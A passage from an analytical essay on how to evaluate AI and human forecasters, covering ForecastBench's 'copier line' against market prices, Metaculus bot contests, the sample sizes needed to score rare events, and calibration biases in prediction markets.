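| GPT-5.2 | 43.5% | −0.42% | 127 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.3% | −1.81% | 155 |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.4% | −1.85% | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3% | −2.68% | 86 |

Return is a poor measure of forecasting accuracy, since the model with the best return never traded. Win rate is no better, because someone who buys contracts at 10 cents should expect to lose nine times out of ten. GLM-4.7 lost almost no money although nearly nine in ten of its settled positions failed, while Grok 4.20 won most of its positions and lost more money.

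Profit also depends on how much a model stakes, when it sells and what trading costs. A model that buys a contract at 50 cents and can resell it for only 48 starts with a 4% loss. The ranking of models can also change with the date on which returns are measured. Grok 4.20's Kalshi account was up 15.5% on 6 February and down 20.0% a month later. As with closing-line value, a trader can profit from being on the right side of the price even if their probability estimate was far too extreme.

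The Kalshi losses suggest that these models couldn't find enough mispriced contracts to cover their costs. Newer systems may be better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, reports startup founders' claims of large trading profits. But founders have more reason to announce gains than losses, so these claims are weak evidence of how a typical system performs.

### When the AI can see the price

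ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from the day the question set was built, ten days before forecasts are due. This complicates the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 claim that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters.

The institute also reported that a system from the startup Cassi AI had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time an AI had done so. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, since many of them call for judgment about one-off events. AI has an advantage on dataset questions because looking up large amounts of data helps in answering them.

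The test of whether Cassi's overall accuracy equaled the superforecasters' gave a one-sided *p*-value of 0.41. The values for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. With values this high, the data can't rule out equal accuracy, but such values would also be common if the true difference were modest. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

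Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied later that month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the argument, but some of its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the superforecasters made them largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally improve their work. Some market questions were also far from novel. One was whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which a sports database can settle.

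Good Judgment also cited the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. It complained that nobody had checked whether the top systems were producing forecasts independently of the market price or just adjusting it.

A correlation that high is suggestive, but it is easier to reach on these questions than it seems. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will agree with the market on most of those. If prices have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, a correlation of 0.994 is still compatible with forecasts that differ from them by about four points.

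Good Judgment cited outside evidence from a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. According to its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based forecasts. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters were 100% sure of a rate cut in September 2025, when the market price was in the low 90s. They were right, but one such success is a small gain, improving the Brier score on that question by 0.0064 against a market price of 92%.

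### The score for copying the price

In August 2026, Dominus worked out what an entrant would score on ForecastBench by simply repeating the price, and called this the "copier line". The calculation follows from the way the benchmark adjusts for difficult questions. It takes the forecaster's Brier score on market questions and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the same questions. The result, *d*, is negative if the forecaster beat the price. The published index is

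100 × [1 − √(*C* + *d*)],

where *C* is the price's average Brier score over all market questions. In August 2026, *C* was 0.0769.

The benchmark bases this adjustment on the market price on the day forecasts are due. An entrant who matched that price would have a *d* of zero and an index of 72.3. The price in the question set is ten days older and slightly less accurate, so an entrant who repeated it would score 70.9. The last column of the table converts each index into a Brier score for a set of questions of average difficulty.

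| Forecast | Index on market questions (higher is better) | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Benchmark's own AI models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Repeating the price in the question set | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Repeating the price on the due date | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 | 0.055 |

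The first two rows come from an experiment by ForecastBench, which gave its own AI models the same questions twice, once with the market price and once without. Without the price, the models did little better than answering 50% to every question, which scores about 50. Adding the price improved 29 of 30 runs, but the models would typically have done even better by just repeating the price. These models are simpler than the systems at the top of the leaderboard, so the experiment can't show how much the best entrants depend on the price.

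Dominus then tested 527 entries that each had at least 50 settled market questions. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate.

The test compares entries with the market price on the due date, which was not in the question set. Dominus describes the comparison as being with the price the entrants had seen. The due-date price is arguably fairer for a system that can search the web, since the system could have looked up a newer price, and the institute gave a similar reason for scoring entries this way. But it makes the test harder than Dominus's description suggests. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no higher than they would have by repeating the older price, though this count does not consider whether the differences were statistically significant.

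Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to significantly beating the market price. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the price's (*p* = 0.004), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better (*p* = 0.017). Neither difference is significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the price, and if none of them had a real advantage, about two would still pass the uncorrected threshold by chance.

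Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The argument is good for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was already at the top of the leaderboard.

The superforecasters had also seen the price, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed "about right". Using a price is sensible, and the copier line separates what a forecaster adds from what was already in the price.

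The published index values for April and August 2026 also can't be compared, because the scale changed between them. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they made no new forecasts and their advantage over the price stayed at 0.017. New questions had raised *C* from about 0.056 to 0.077, which lowers the index for the same advantage.

Subtracting the price's score doesn't fully remove differences between question sets either. Forecasters do better relative to the market when the price is near 50% than when it is near 0 or 100%. Dominus estimated that correcting for this would change the superforecasters' advantage only from 0.0173 to 0.0179, so the mix of questions doesn't explain their good result.

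### An AI that did beat the price

Alur and colleagues seem to contradict the finding that no entry clearly beats the market. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench's July 2024 round, their system had a Brier score of 0.075, compared with 0.096 for the market price alone. It still scored 0.085 when they hid the price, so it can't have been copying it.

The two findings differ partly because they are based on different questions. The 76 questions all belong to one round, while the copier-line analysis covers 33 rounds and more than 3,000 questions. The price seems to have been unusually easy to beat in that round. Its Brier score was 0.100 on the questions that had settled by August 2026, compared with 0.077 across the whole pool. Harder questions alone could explain the worse score, but the superforecasters also did much better than the price on the same 76 questions, scoring 0.074. Their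 advantage in the copier-line analysis comes entirely from this round.

With 76 questions, a few surprises can also decide the result. The system's total squared error was 1.6 points lower than the market price's. If two events priced at 10% had happened, the price's squared error on them would have totaled 1.62 points. A system that gave both events a 100% chance and matched the price on every other question would have had about the same advantage.

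Some of the 76 questions may not have been scored against real outcomes. Dominus counts only 57 settled market questions among those the superforecasters answered in that round. If the 76 come from the same set, some were still open when Alur and colleagues ran their test in 2025, and under the original rule they would have been scored against a later crowd forecast.

Search results could also leak answers, because the researchers ran the test after many of the events had happened. They estimated that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. When they replaced the forecasts on questions with suspected leaks with 50%, the Brier score on the full set of questions worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. So leaks probably explain little of the system's overall accuracy, although this check covered far more questions than the 76 from markets.

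The system did worse against heavily traded markets. Alur and colleagues used it to forecast 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that settled in April and May 2025, at five dates each. Over these 1,610 forecasts, the system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. But a blend that gave the AI about one-third of the weight and the price the rest scored 0.106, better than either alone. The 95% interval for the AI's weight ran from 0.12 to 0.47. By the test that Pitcan's soccer models failed, the system's forecasts contained information that the market price lacked.

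Together, the two analyses suggest that most AI entries add no predictive information to a market price, while a few strong systems probably add a little. There is weaker evidence that any of them beats a heavily traded market without using its price.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, one of the platforms that supply questions to ForecastBench, runs a contest called FutureEval that avoids part of this problem. It scores a team of bots and a team of professional forecasters on the same questions after they settle, so the scoring uses no market prices. In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Metaculus reports that ten professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions.

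| Contest | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson reports that neither the professionals' lead in summer 2026 (*p* = 0.935) nor the bots' improvement since spring (*p* = 0.784) was close to statistically significant. The bots' improvement since 2025 is much clearer. The 95% interval for their score, where zero means a tie, was −28.6 to −11.4 in the second quarter of 2025 and −4.9 to 2.4 in spring 2026, so the intervals don't overlap.

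These results support the institute's claim of near-parity, using human forecasts made for the same contest. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals lead the bots by a large margin, but they did not in either 2026 contest. Individual professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten outscored every bot in the summer. The bot team also consisted of the ten best of 274 bots, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

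Bots in the contest may still find and copy market prices for similar questions elsewhere. The questions also settle within months. ForecastBench's comparison with humans will be fairer once forecasts from the new superforecaster round, which the institute planned for autumn 2026, replace those from 2024.

### Reporting the skill added to the price

Dominus recommends publishing the copier line next to every ForecastBench score. The same idea works for any evaluation in which a market price exists. The evaluator records the price at the time of the forecast and, once the questions settle, subtracts the forecaster's Brier score from the price's. The difference is the skill added, which is zero for anyone who just repeats the price. Most of the results in this section can be put in that form:

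| Forecaster | Settled questions | Price's Brier score | Forecaster's Brier score | Skill added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster, July 2024 round | 76, some perhaps still open | 0.096 | 0.075 | +0.021 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 round | 57 | 0.100 | 0.083 | +0.017 |
| Gemini, World Cup | 104 | 0.498 | 0.497 | +0.001 |
| AIA Forecaster, heavily traded markets | 322, at five dates each | 0.111 | 0.126 | −0.015 |
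| The same forecasts blended with the price | 322, at five dates each | 0.111 | 0.106 | +0.005 |

(The World Cup scores add up the errors on three possible results, so they are larger than the others. Their price is also the closing price, which is slightly newer than the forecast.)

The last two rows show why a single number isn't enough. The AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the heavily traded markets, but combining its forecasts with the market price could still have improved on the price alone. An evaluator should therefore also report how well the combined forecast does and say whether the AI could see the price, since a system that does well with the price may be of little use on questions that have no market. The number of settled questions matters just as much. For the superforecasters' 57 questions, the 95% interval for skill added runs from 0.002 to 0.035, so their true advantage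 over the price could be almost nothing or twice the estimate.

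## Why rare and few outcomes defeat ordinary scoring

With more settled questions, an evaluator could estimate the superforecasters' advantage over the market price more precisely, and simple formulas can be used to calculate how many are needed. A few hundred may be enough for a good forecaster on ordinary questions, but questions about rare events can require thousands.

### How many ordinary questions are enough

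In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate the number for a benchmark in which AI systems forecast yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. The systems submit sealed forecasts before a deadline and reveal them afterwards, so they can't copy each other. The benchmark's Alpha Score is the same as skill added, the market price's Brier score minus the system's.

Let *b* be the market price, *p* the system's forecast and *q* the true chance. On a single question, the Alpha Score has a standard deviation of

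2 × |*b* − *p*| × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume even odds and a forecast 15 points away from the price, which makes the standard deviation on each question 0.15. If the system's true edge is 0.02, this noise is more than seven times as large.

They want a test that a system with no edge would pass only 5% of the time, and that a system with a real edge would pass 80% of the time (80% power). The true edge then has to be 2.487 standard errors above zero. The first 1.645 bring it up to the threshold, and another 0.842 make it clear the threshold four times out of five. Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the standard deviation by √*n*, so the number needed is

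*n* = (2.487 × 0.15 / edge)².

| True edge in Brier score | Settled questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

Detecting an edge half as large takes four times as many questions, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. By the same formula, 104 questions, the number of matches in *LLM-SoccerArena*, are enough to detect only edges of about 0.037 or more.

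The fourfold increase depends on keeping the 15-point gap fixed. If the system's forecasts are exactly right, its edge is the square of the gap, so a smaller edge comes with a smaller gap and less noise. An edge of 0.02 then takes about 310 questions to detect, and an edge of 0.01 takes about 620, only twice as many.

In the paper's simulation, the three best systems beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005 after about 350 questions each, but none of these leads was statistically significant. Detecting true edges of that size would take 5,600 to 15,500 questions.

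### A 1% chance or a 0.1% chance?

Suppose the true chance of each event is 1%. One forecaster says 1% every time, and another says 0.1%. The second forecast is too low by a factor of ten, an error that could determine whether a government prepares for a pandemic.

The calculation uses the formulas in Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, for the mean and variance of a score difference. Under the log score, the correct forecaster gains ln(0.01/0.001) = 2.303 on the other when the event happens, and loses ln(0.999/0.99) = 0.00905 when it doesn't. The expected gain per question is

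0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.01407.

The standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99) times the difference between the two results, or 0.0995 × 2.312 = 0.2300. The expected gain reaches two standard errors when

*n* = (2 × 0.2300/0.01407)² ≈ 1,070.

The same steps for the Brier score give a larger number:

| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecaster's gain if the event happens | 2.303 | 0.017901 |
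| Correct forecaster's loss if it doesn't | 0.00905 | 0.000099 |
| Expected gain per question | 0.01407 | 0.000081 |
| Standard deviation per question | 0.2300 | 0.00179 |
| Questions needed | about 1,070 | about 1,960 |

An evaluator who could find 100 independent questions of this kind a year would need more than ten years using the log score and almost 20 using the Brier score. Even then, the observed gap would fall short of two standard errors about half the time.

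The evaluator has to wait for enough events to occur, and about 11 should occur in 1,070 questions. If the true chance and the forecasts were both ten times smaller, the log score would need about 10,800 questions, which should again include about 11 events.

Until the first event happens, the wrong forecaster is ahead under both scores. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 events happens, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37.

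A long run without any events puts an upper limit on their probability. If each trial has probability *p*, the chance of seeing nothing in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a limit of *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After 300 trials with no events, any probability up to about 1% is still plausible, so the record can't distinguish 1% from 0.1%. Ruling out probabilities above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an event.

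If an event hasn't happened in 80 years, its annual risk could still be anywhere from zero to 3.75%. At 3.75% a year, it would be about 98% likely to happen at least once in the next century.

### Small errors in the score, large errors in the forecast

The Brier score needs nearly twice as many questions because it depends on the absolute difference between probabilities, and 0.1% and 1% differ by only 0.9 percentage points. The tenfold error adds only 0.000081 per question to the second forecaster's score. The superforecasters' advantage over the market price, 0.017, was about 200 times as large.

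Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues for abandoning the Brier score because a forecast of zero can score better than a small positive forecast, even when the event is possible. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 400. Serafini and colleagues note that, more generally, zero beats any forecast that is more than twice the true chance.

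When the true probability is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 1 in 400, because zero is closer to the truth. But someone who believes a forecast of zero has no reason to take precautions. For decisions about unlikely events with large consequences, *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) prefers the log score, which gives a score of minus infinity to a forecast of zero if the event happens.

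Neither score is reliable when many questions are settled wrongly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites error rates of 1% to 5% for an automated system that looked up the answers. If an evaluator gets 1% of answers wrong, events with a true chance of 0.1% will seem to happen about 1.1% of the time. A forecaster who says 1% will then score better than one who correctly says 0.1%.

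Mixing rare questions with ordinary ones makes skill on the rare ones even harder to see. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions at even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the other questions. Another is only somewhat better than chance on the even-odds questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score, even-odds questions | Brier score, rare questions | Average |
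|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the base rate | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Somewhat better on even-odds questions | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

A forecaster who foresaw every rare event can still rank second when all questions are scored together. An evaluator who cares about rare events should report the scores on them separately, although those scores will be noisier because they are based on fewer questions.

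### Scoring only the disasters that happened

Another way to focus on rare events is to wait for a disaster and ask who predicted it. Newspapers did this after the 2008 financial crisis by celebrating economists who had predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this kind of evaluation rewards people who always predict disaster.

Suppose an alarmist gives a 90% chance to every event that has a 1% chance. On the events that happen, the alarmist's Brier score is 0.01, and a forecaster who correctly said 1% gets 0.98. Across all the questions, the alarmist gets 0.80 and the correct forecaster gets 0.01.

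The dilemma also affects forecasts of quantities. In a simulation, Lerch and colleagues compared a forecaster who knew everything predictable about the outcome with one who added 2.5 to the first one's forecasts. Over all 10,000 cases, the first forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the second had 6.96. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the first had 2.12 and the second had 1.61, so the deliberately wrong forecaster looked better.

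Real economic forecasts gave equally misleading results. Scoring four models only on quarters with high US inflation made all four seem to forecast inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter. That makes no sense, since the models had more information about the current quarter.

Judging a forecast by a single outcome can harm people. In 2009 an earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, killed 309 people, and a court later convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. According to Serafini and colleagues, the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila was about 1 in 1,000 in the days before it struck. One earthquake can't show that this estimate was wrong. To check it, an evaluator would have to look at the many other times and places where the same model gave a similar chance.

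Evaluators can avoid the dilemma by grouping questions by forecast instead of by outcome, such as by collecting all the 1% forecasts and counting how many of the events happened. If they select only the events that happened, even a calibrated forecaster will seem to have underestimated the danger, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains.

The choice of score can also reverse a comparison between AI and older methods. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI weather models with a physics-based model from the European weather centre ECMWF on forecasts of record heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model generally won when the score covered only the records that occurred, but the AI models generally won at longer lead times when the score also counted false alarms.

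The physics-based model predicted 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, and 65% of those predictions were false alarms. Aurora, one of the AI models, had a false-alarm rate of 29% but missed 73% of the heat records. Scoring only the records that occurred hides the physics-based model's main weakness, its false alarms.

The second score isn't neutral either. It can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, and it suits models trained to minimize squared error. Biegert and colleagues found that the models discriminated about equally well and differed mainly in calibration. A user who fears missed heat waves more than false alarms could reasonably prefer the physics-based model.

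### Giving rare events more weight

Evaluators can emphasize extreme events and still score every forecast. For a forecast of inflation, they can turn each high threshold into a yes-or-no question, such as whether inflation will exceed 5%, calculate a Brier score for each question, and add up the scores. Forecasts followed by ordinary inflation still count, so false alarms lower a forecaster's standing. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, scoring forecasts in this way put the correct forecaster back in first place.

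Tail-weighted scores don't necessarily make the better forecaster easier to identify. In most of the simulations, tests based on them did no better than tests based on ordinary scores. The Neyman-Pearson lemma partly explains why. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares the probabilities they gave to everything that happened, as the ordinary log score does. A score based only on the tail leaves out some of that evidence.

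Until an extreme outcome occurs, tail-weighted scores always favor the forecaster who gave the tail less probability, even if that forecast is wrong. Lerch and colleagues simulated 100 outcomes from a distribution in which extremes were more common than under a normal curve. As they moved the threshold further into the tail, their tests increasingly favored the normal curve over a forecast that was closer to the truth.

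Extra weight doesn't help in the 1% example either, because it lets an evaluator decide which errors matter most but doesn't add any outcomes. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both the expected gap and its standard error by 100, so the log score still needs about 1,070 questions.

A proposal from July 2026 makes that decision explicit. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study estimates of how often a language model will produce a particular output, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. If *q* is the true probability and *p* the estimate, their penalty is the integral from *q* to *p* of

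(*t* − *q*)(*t* + *ε*)^(−*α*) d*t*.

The small number *ε* keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The evaluator chooses *α* to set how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. For a true probability of 1%, and with *ε* small enough to ignore, the effect is large:

- With *α* = 0, which amounts to squared error, an estimate of 10% costs 100 times as much as an estimate of 0.1%.
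- With *α* = 1.5, the two estimates cost the same.
- With *α* = 2, the estimate of 0.1% costs nearly five times as much as the estimate of 10%.

The choice of *α* changed which estimation method was most accurate. With *α* = 1.5, the researchers' own method was the most accurate on two of three small language models and tied on the third. With *α* = 2, an older method did better because its estimates tended to be too high. Evaluators should therefore choose *α* before they see the results, based on the harm each kind of error would do.

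This approach worked because earlier researchers had produced good estimates of the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs and counting the outputs. Even in a sample that large, an output with a one-in-a-billion chance should appear only about four times, so the estimates for the rarest outputs are noisy. For wars and pandemics, evaluators usually have one outcome per question and no way to rerun the event.

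### A hundred questions that depend on one election

Asking more questions helps only if the outcomes are reasonably independent. In September 2024, many questions about US policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. Questions about job losses, chip demand and AI companies' revenue may similarly depend on how fast AI improves.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hidden coin toss. Every question in the set has a two-thirds chance of "yes" if the coin lands heads and a one-third chance if it lands tails. Before the toss, each question has a 50% chance of "yes", but any two outcomes have a correlation of 1/9.

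With an average correlation *r* between *n* outcomes, their mean is as noisy as the mean of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent outcomes. For 100 questions and a correlation of 1/9, this is 100/12, or about eight. Adding more questions of the same kind can never bring it above nine.

Weaker correlations also increase the number of questions needed. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume independent questions in their calculation, though they note that several markets may concern the same election. Their benchmark has about seven questions in each round. If the score differences within a round had a correlation of 0.1, detecting an edge of 0.02 would take about 560 questions instead of 348.

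A papal election is an extreme case. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking of each of 100 cardinals whether he will become pope. Someone who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is certain to look perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 100 will win. A better-informed forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the others 0.5%. If a front-runner wins, this forecaster looks worse calibrated, since one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but still has a better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099. The 100 questions cover only one election, so neither result is much evidence of how well the forecasters would do at the next one.

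When questions share a cause, forecasters in a contest also have a reason to gamble. In the hidden-coin example, an honest forecaster gives every question 50% and gets a log score of −0.69 per question. A gambler who bets on heads gives every question 67%, for an expected score of −0.64 if the hidden coin lands heads and −0.87 if it lands tails, an average of −0.75. Honesty therefore gives the better expected score, but with many questions, a gambler who guessed the coin correctly will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster.

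The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said they had arranged their answers to maximize their chance of coming first, not the accuracy of each answer. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI forecasters do the same. Even without such a strategy, if developers enter many systems with different biases, the one whose bias matches the year's main event may come first and look more skilled than it is.

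A scoring method based on betting caused a related problem in earthquake research. Forecasters bet against one another on whether an earthquake would happen in each area. Serafini and colleagues prove that, in general, this score doesn't favor the true probabilities, and that the direction of its bias depends on which other forecasts are included.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a new forecast date, to make gambling less effective. A forecaster who bets everything on one election may win one period but is unlikely to keep winning. However, US presidential elections allow a new test only every four years.

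## Where the sports-market setting fails to carry over

When outcomes are this scarce, scoring forecasts against a price looks more attractive, but the value of the score depends on how accurate the price is. Closing lines earned their reputation for accuracy in an unusually favorable setting. The table compares a football game with the question of whether some catastrophe will happen by 2050.

| Condition for trusting the price | Football game | Catastrophe by 2050 |
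|---|---|---|
| Researchers have tested prices in the same range | Thousands of games, mostly between 10% and 90% | Few tested prices near 1% |
| Trading ends at a natural point | Kickoff | Only the deadline itself |
| Correcting a wrong price pays | Winners get their money within hours | Money is stuck for decades |
| Winners can collect | Yes | Perhaps not after the worst outcomes |
| Feedback is frequent and the future resembles the past | Hundreds of similar games a season | Almost no feedback |
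| The priced events resemble the ones of interest | Bookmakers price every game | Someone must think of the question and attract traders |
| Everyone agrees on what happened | The final score | Depends on the wording |
| The forecast doesn't affect the event | Almost always | A warning may lead to precautions |

Few markets outside sport meet all of these conditions, and several have records long enough to show what happens when one is missing.

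### Long odds are barely tested, even in sport

Bookmakers set point spreads so that each side of the bet has about a 50% chance of winning, so even a long record of spread bets tests calibration only near 50%. Moneylines cover a wider range of probabilities, but few teams in the major American leagues start a game with a chance as low as 2%, so moneylines provide few tests of forecasts that low.

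The longest odds in sport are on whole seasons. Leicester City won the Premier League, England's top soccer league, in 2015–16. Before the season, British bookmakers had offered 5,000-to-1 on the team to win, which implies a chance of 1 in 5,001, or 0.02%.

One title is weak evidence that the odds were badly wrong. Suppose that ten clubs had started at 5,000-to-1 in each of the league's 24 seasons up to then. If those odds were exactly right, the chance that at least one of the 240 entries would win was 4.7%. One winner in 240 gives a 95% interval for the true rate of about 0.01% to 2.3%, so the true chance could have been anywhere from half to 100 times what the odds implied. Bookmakers also had little reason to estimate it more precisely, because few customers bet on such clubs at any odds.

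Prediction markets have far more low prices to check. Bürgi and colleagues collected prices for 46,282 contracts on Kalshi from 2021 to April 2025, and about two-thirds of the prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, so the events they bet on happened less than half as often as the prices implied.

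Kalshi's prices in that period were also whole numbers of cents from 1 to 99, so a price couldn't show whether an event had a 1% chance or a 0.1% chance.

Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found a related pattern in 41.6 million Kalshi trades, with traders betting too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle as "no". Questions about unusual events mostly settle as "no" too.

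### No closing price before the deadline

A game's closing line is a forecast made just before play starts, when the lineups are known. A question such as "Will this happen by the end of the year?" has no equivalent moment, because the event could happen on any day. The question's price also depends partly on how much time is left.

Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023) opened in June 2023 with a deadline of July 2025. The crowd's final forecast was 0.1%, and the question settled as "no". Scoring an early forecast by its distance from 0.1% would favor anyone who had said "almost impossible" two years before, even though the final forecast was that low mostly because time had nearly run out.

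Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within a year, and the risk is the same every day. If it hasn't happened after six months, the fair price is 10.6%. If an evaluator looks only at questions that are still open and compares the original forecasts with that price, the correct forecast of 20% has a squared distance of 0.0089, while a forecast of 10%, half the right number, scores better at 0.00003.

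The evaluator can fix this by also counting the 10.6% of questions on which the event has already happened, using a price of 100% for each. The averages are then 0.0755 for the correct forecast and 0.0855 for the other. An evaluator should therefore choose the scoring date in advance and include every question that settled before it.

That rule doesn't help much with very distant deadlines. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) stays open until 2070. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from before 2030 to August 2045. Any scoring date before the answer is known is arbitrary. If nothing relevant happens between the forecast and the scoring date, the later crowd knows no more than the forecaster it is supposed to judge.

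### Correcting a distant price may not pay

A sports bettor who wins gets the money back in time to bet again the next day. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out what happens when traders have to wait. Let *p* be the price of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, *q* a trader's belief, and *b* the amount that each dollar must grow to by settlement to be worth tying up. The trader buys "yes" only if

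*q* > *pb*,

and buys "no" only if

1 − *q* > (1 − *p*)*b*.

At a price of 80 cents and with *b* at 1.1, people will buy "yes" only if they think the chance is above 88%, which is 8 points over the price, but they will buy "no" if they think it is below 78%, which is only 2 points under. Waiting therefore deters more buyers of "yes" than of "no", and the price falls. Below 50 cents, waiting deters more buyers of "no" and the price rises, so prices on distant events drift toward 50%.

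Their data fit this. They examined 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a prediction exchange that has since closed. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. The errors were larger in politics, where the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%, and for trades made more than 100 days before settlement. Traders also know less when an event is far away, which could explain part of the larger error in those early trades.

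Buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every one priced below it would have returned 9.55% on the later half of the data. That would have been no gain to a trader who wanted 25% a year for tying up money. Intrade paid interest only on balances above $20,000, and Page and Clemen suspect the interest was too little, because skilled traders could earn more by using the same money for a series of short bets.

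When a contract takes decades to settle, the same conditions leave a wide range of wrong prices uncorrected. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 24 years if a pandemic has occurred, and a trader thinks the chance is 1% and can earn 4% a year elsewhere. Each dollar invested elsewhere would grow to $2.56. The trader would buy "yes" only below 0.4 cents and "no" only if "yes" cost more than 61 cents. Between those prices, the trader has no reason to trade, even if sure that the price is wrong. Paying traders a market rate of interest on their stakes would remove most of this gap, but they would still want to use the money sooner.

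According to the model, nobody should trade at very low prices on distant events, but some people did on Intrade. Page and Clemen suggest these traders may have enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price, and neither motive is a good reason to trust the resulting prices.

Fees and small stakes make very low prices harder still to correct. During the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged people who accepted another trader's offer

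0.07 × *P* × (1 − *P*) dollars per contract,

where *P* is the price in dollars. Suppose a "yes" contract costs 1 cent and the true chance is 0.1%, so the price is ten times too high. To profit from this, a trader has to pay 99 cents for a "no" contract that is worth 99.9 cents on average. After a fee of 0.07 cents, the expected profit is 0.83 cents, or 0.8% of the stake. Money in a savings account at 4% would earn that in 11 weeks, so anyone with longer to wait would do better to leave the price alone.

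The markets are also small. The median Kalshi contract attracted $8,982 in total, counting both sides. Returns are risky too, since people whose own offers were accepted on contracts costing 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 33%.

More trading may not be enough to remove the bias. Bürgi and colleagues sorted contracts into five groups by volume and found the bias in all of them. In Page and Clemen's data, volume had no significant effect on calibration. The finance researcher Paul Tetlock found that greater liquidity, or ease of trading, did not reduce pricing errors and sometimes increased them.

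*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay from the founder of Sentinel, a group that forecasts large-scale risks, imagines 100 questions about the future of AI on Polymarket, each with $1 million of liquidity, though it adds that there are more efficient ways to spend $100 million. Such markets could give useful prices for questions that have middling probabilities and resolve soon, but the evidence from Kalshi and Intrade gives little reason to expect accurate prices for a 1% risk in 2050.

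### Whose belief is the price?

Even without fees or delays, a price may not equal what traders believe on average. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2005) considered a market in which each trader stakes a fixed budget on whichever side looks like the better bet. Every "yes" contract needs a matching "no" contract. If a "yes" contract costs 10 cents, a "no" contract costs 90 cents, so the market balances only when traders stake nine times as much on "no" as on "yes".

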